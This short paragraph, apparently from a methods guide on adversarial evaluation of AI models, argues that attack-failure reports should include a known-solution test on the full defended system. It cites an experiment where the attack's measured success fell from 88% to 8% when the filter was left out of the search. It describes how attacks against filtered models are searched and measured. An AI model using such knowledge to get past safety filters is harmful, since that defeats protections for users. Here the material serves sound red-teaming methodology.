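Researchers who report that an attack failed should also report whether the same search can find a known solution. For a defended model, they should plant that solution in the complete system, because a search that works on the bare model can fail once a filter is added. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, leaving the filter out of the search reduced the attack's success rate from 88% to 8%. A known-solution test on the full system could have exposed that mistake before anyone credited the filter with stopping the attack.
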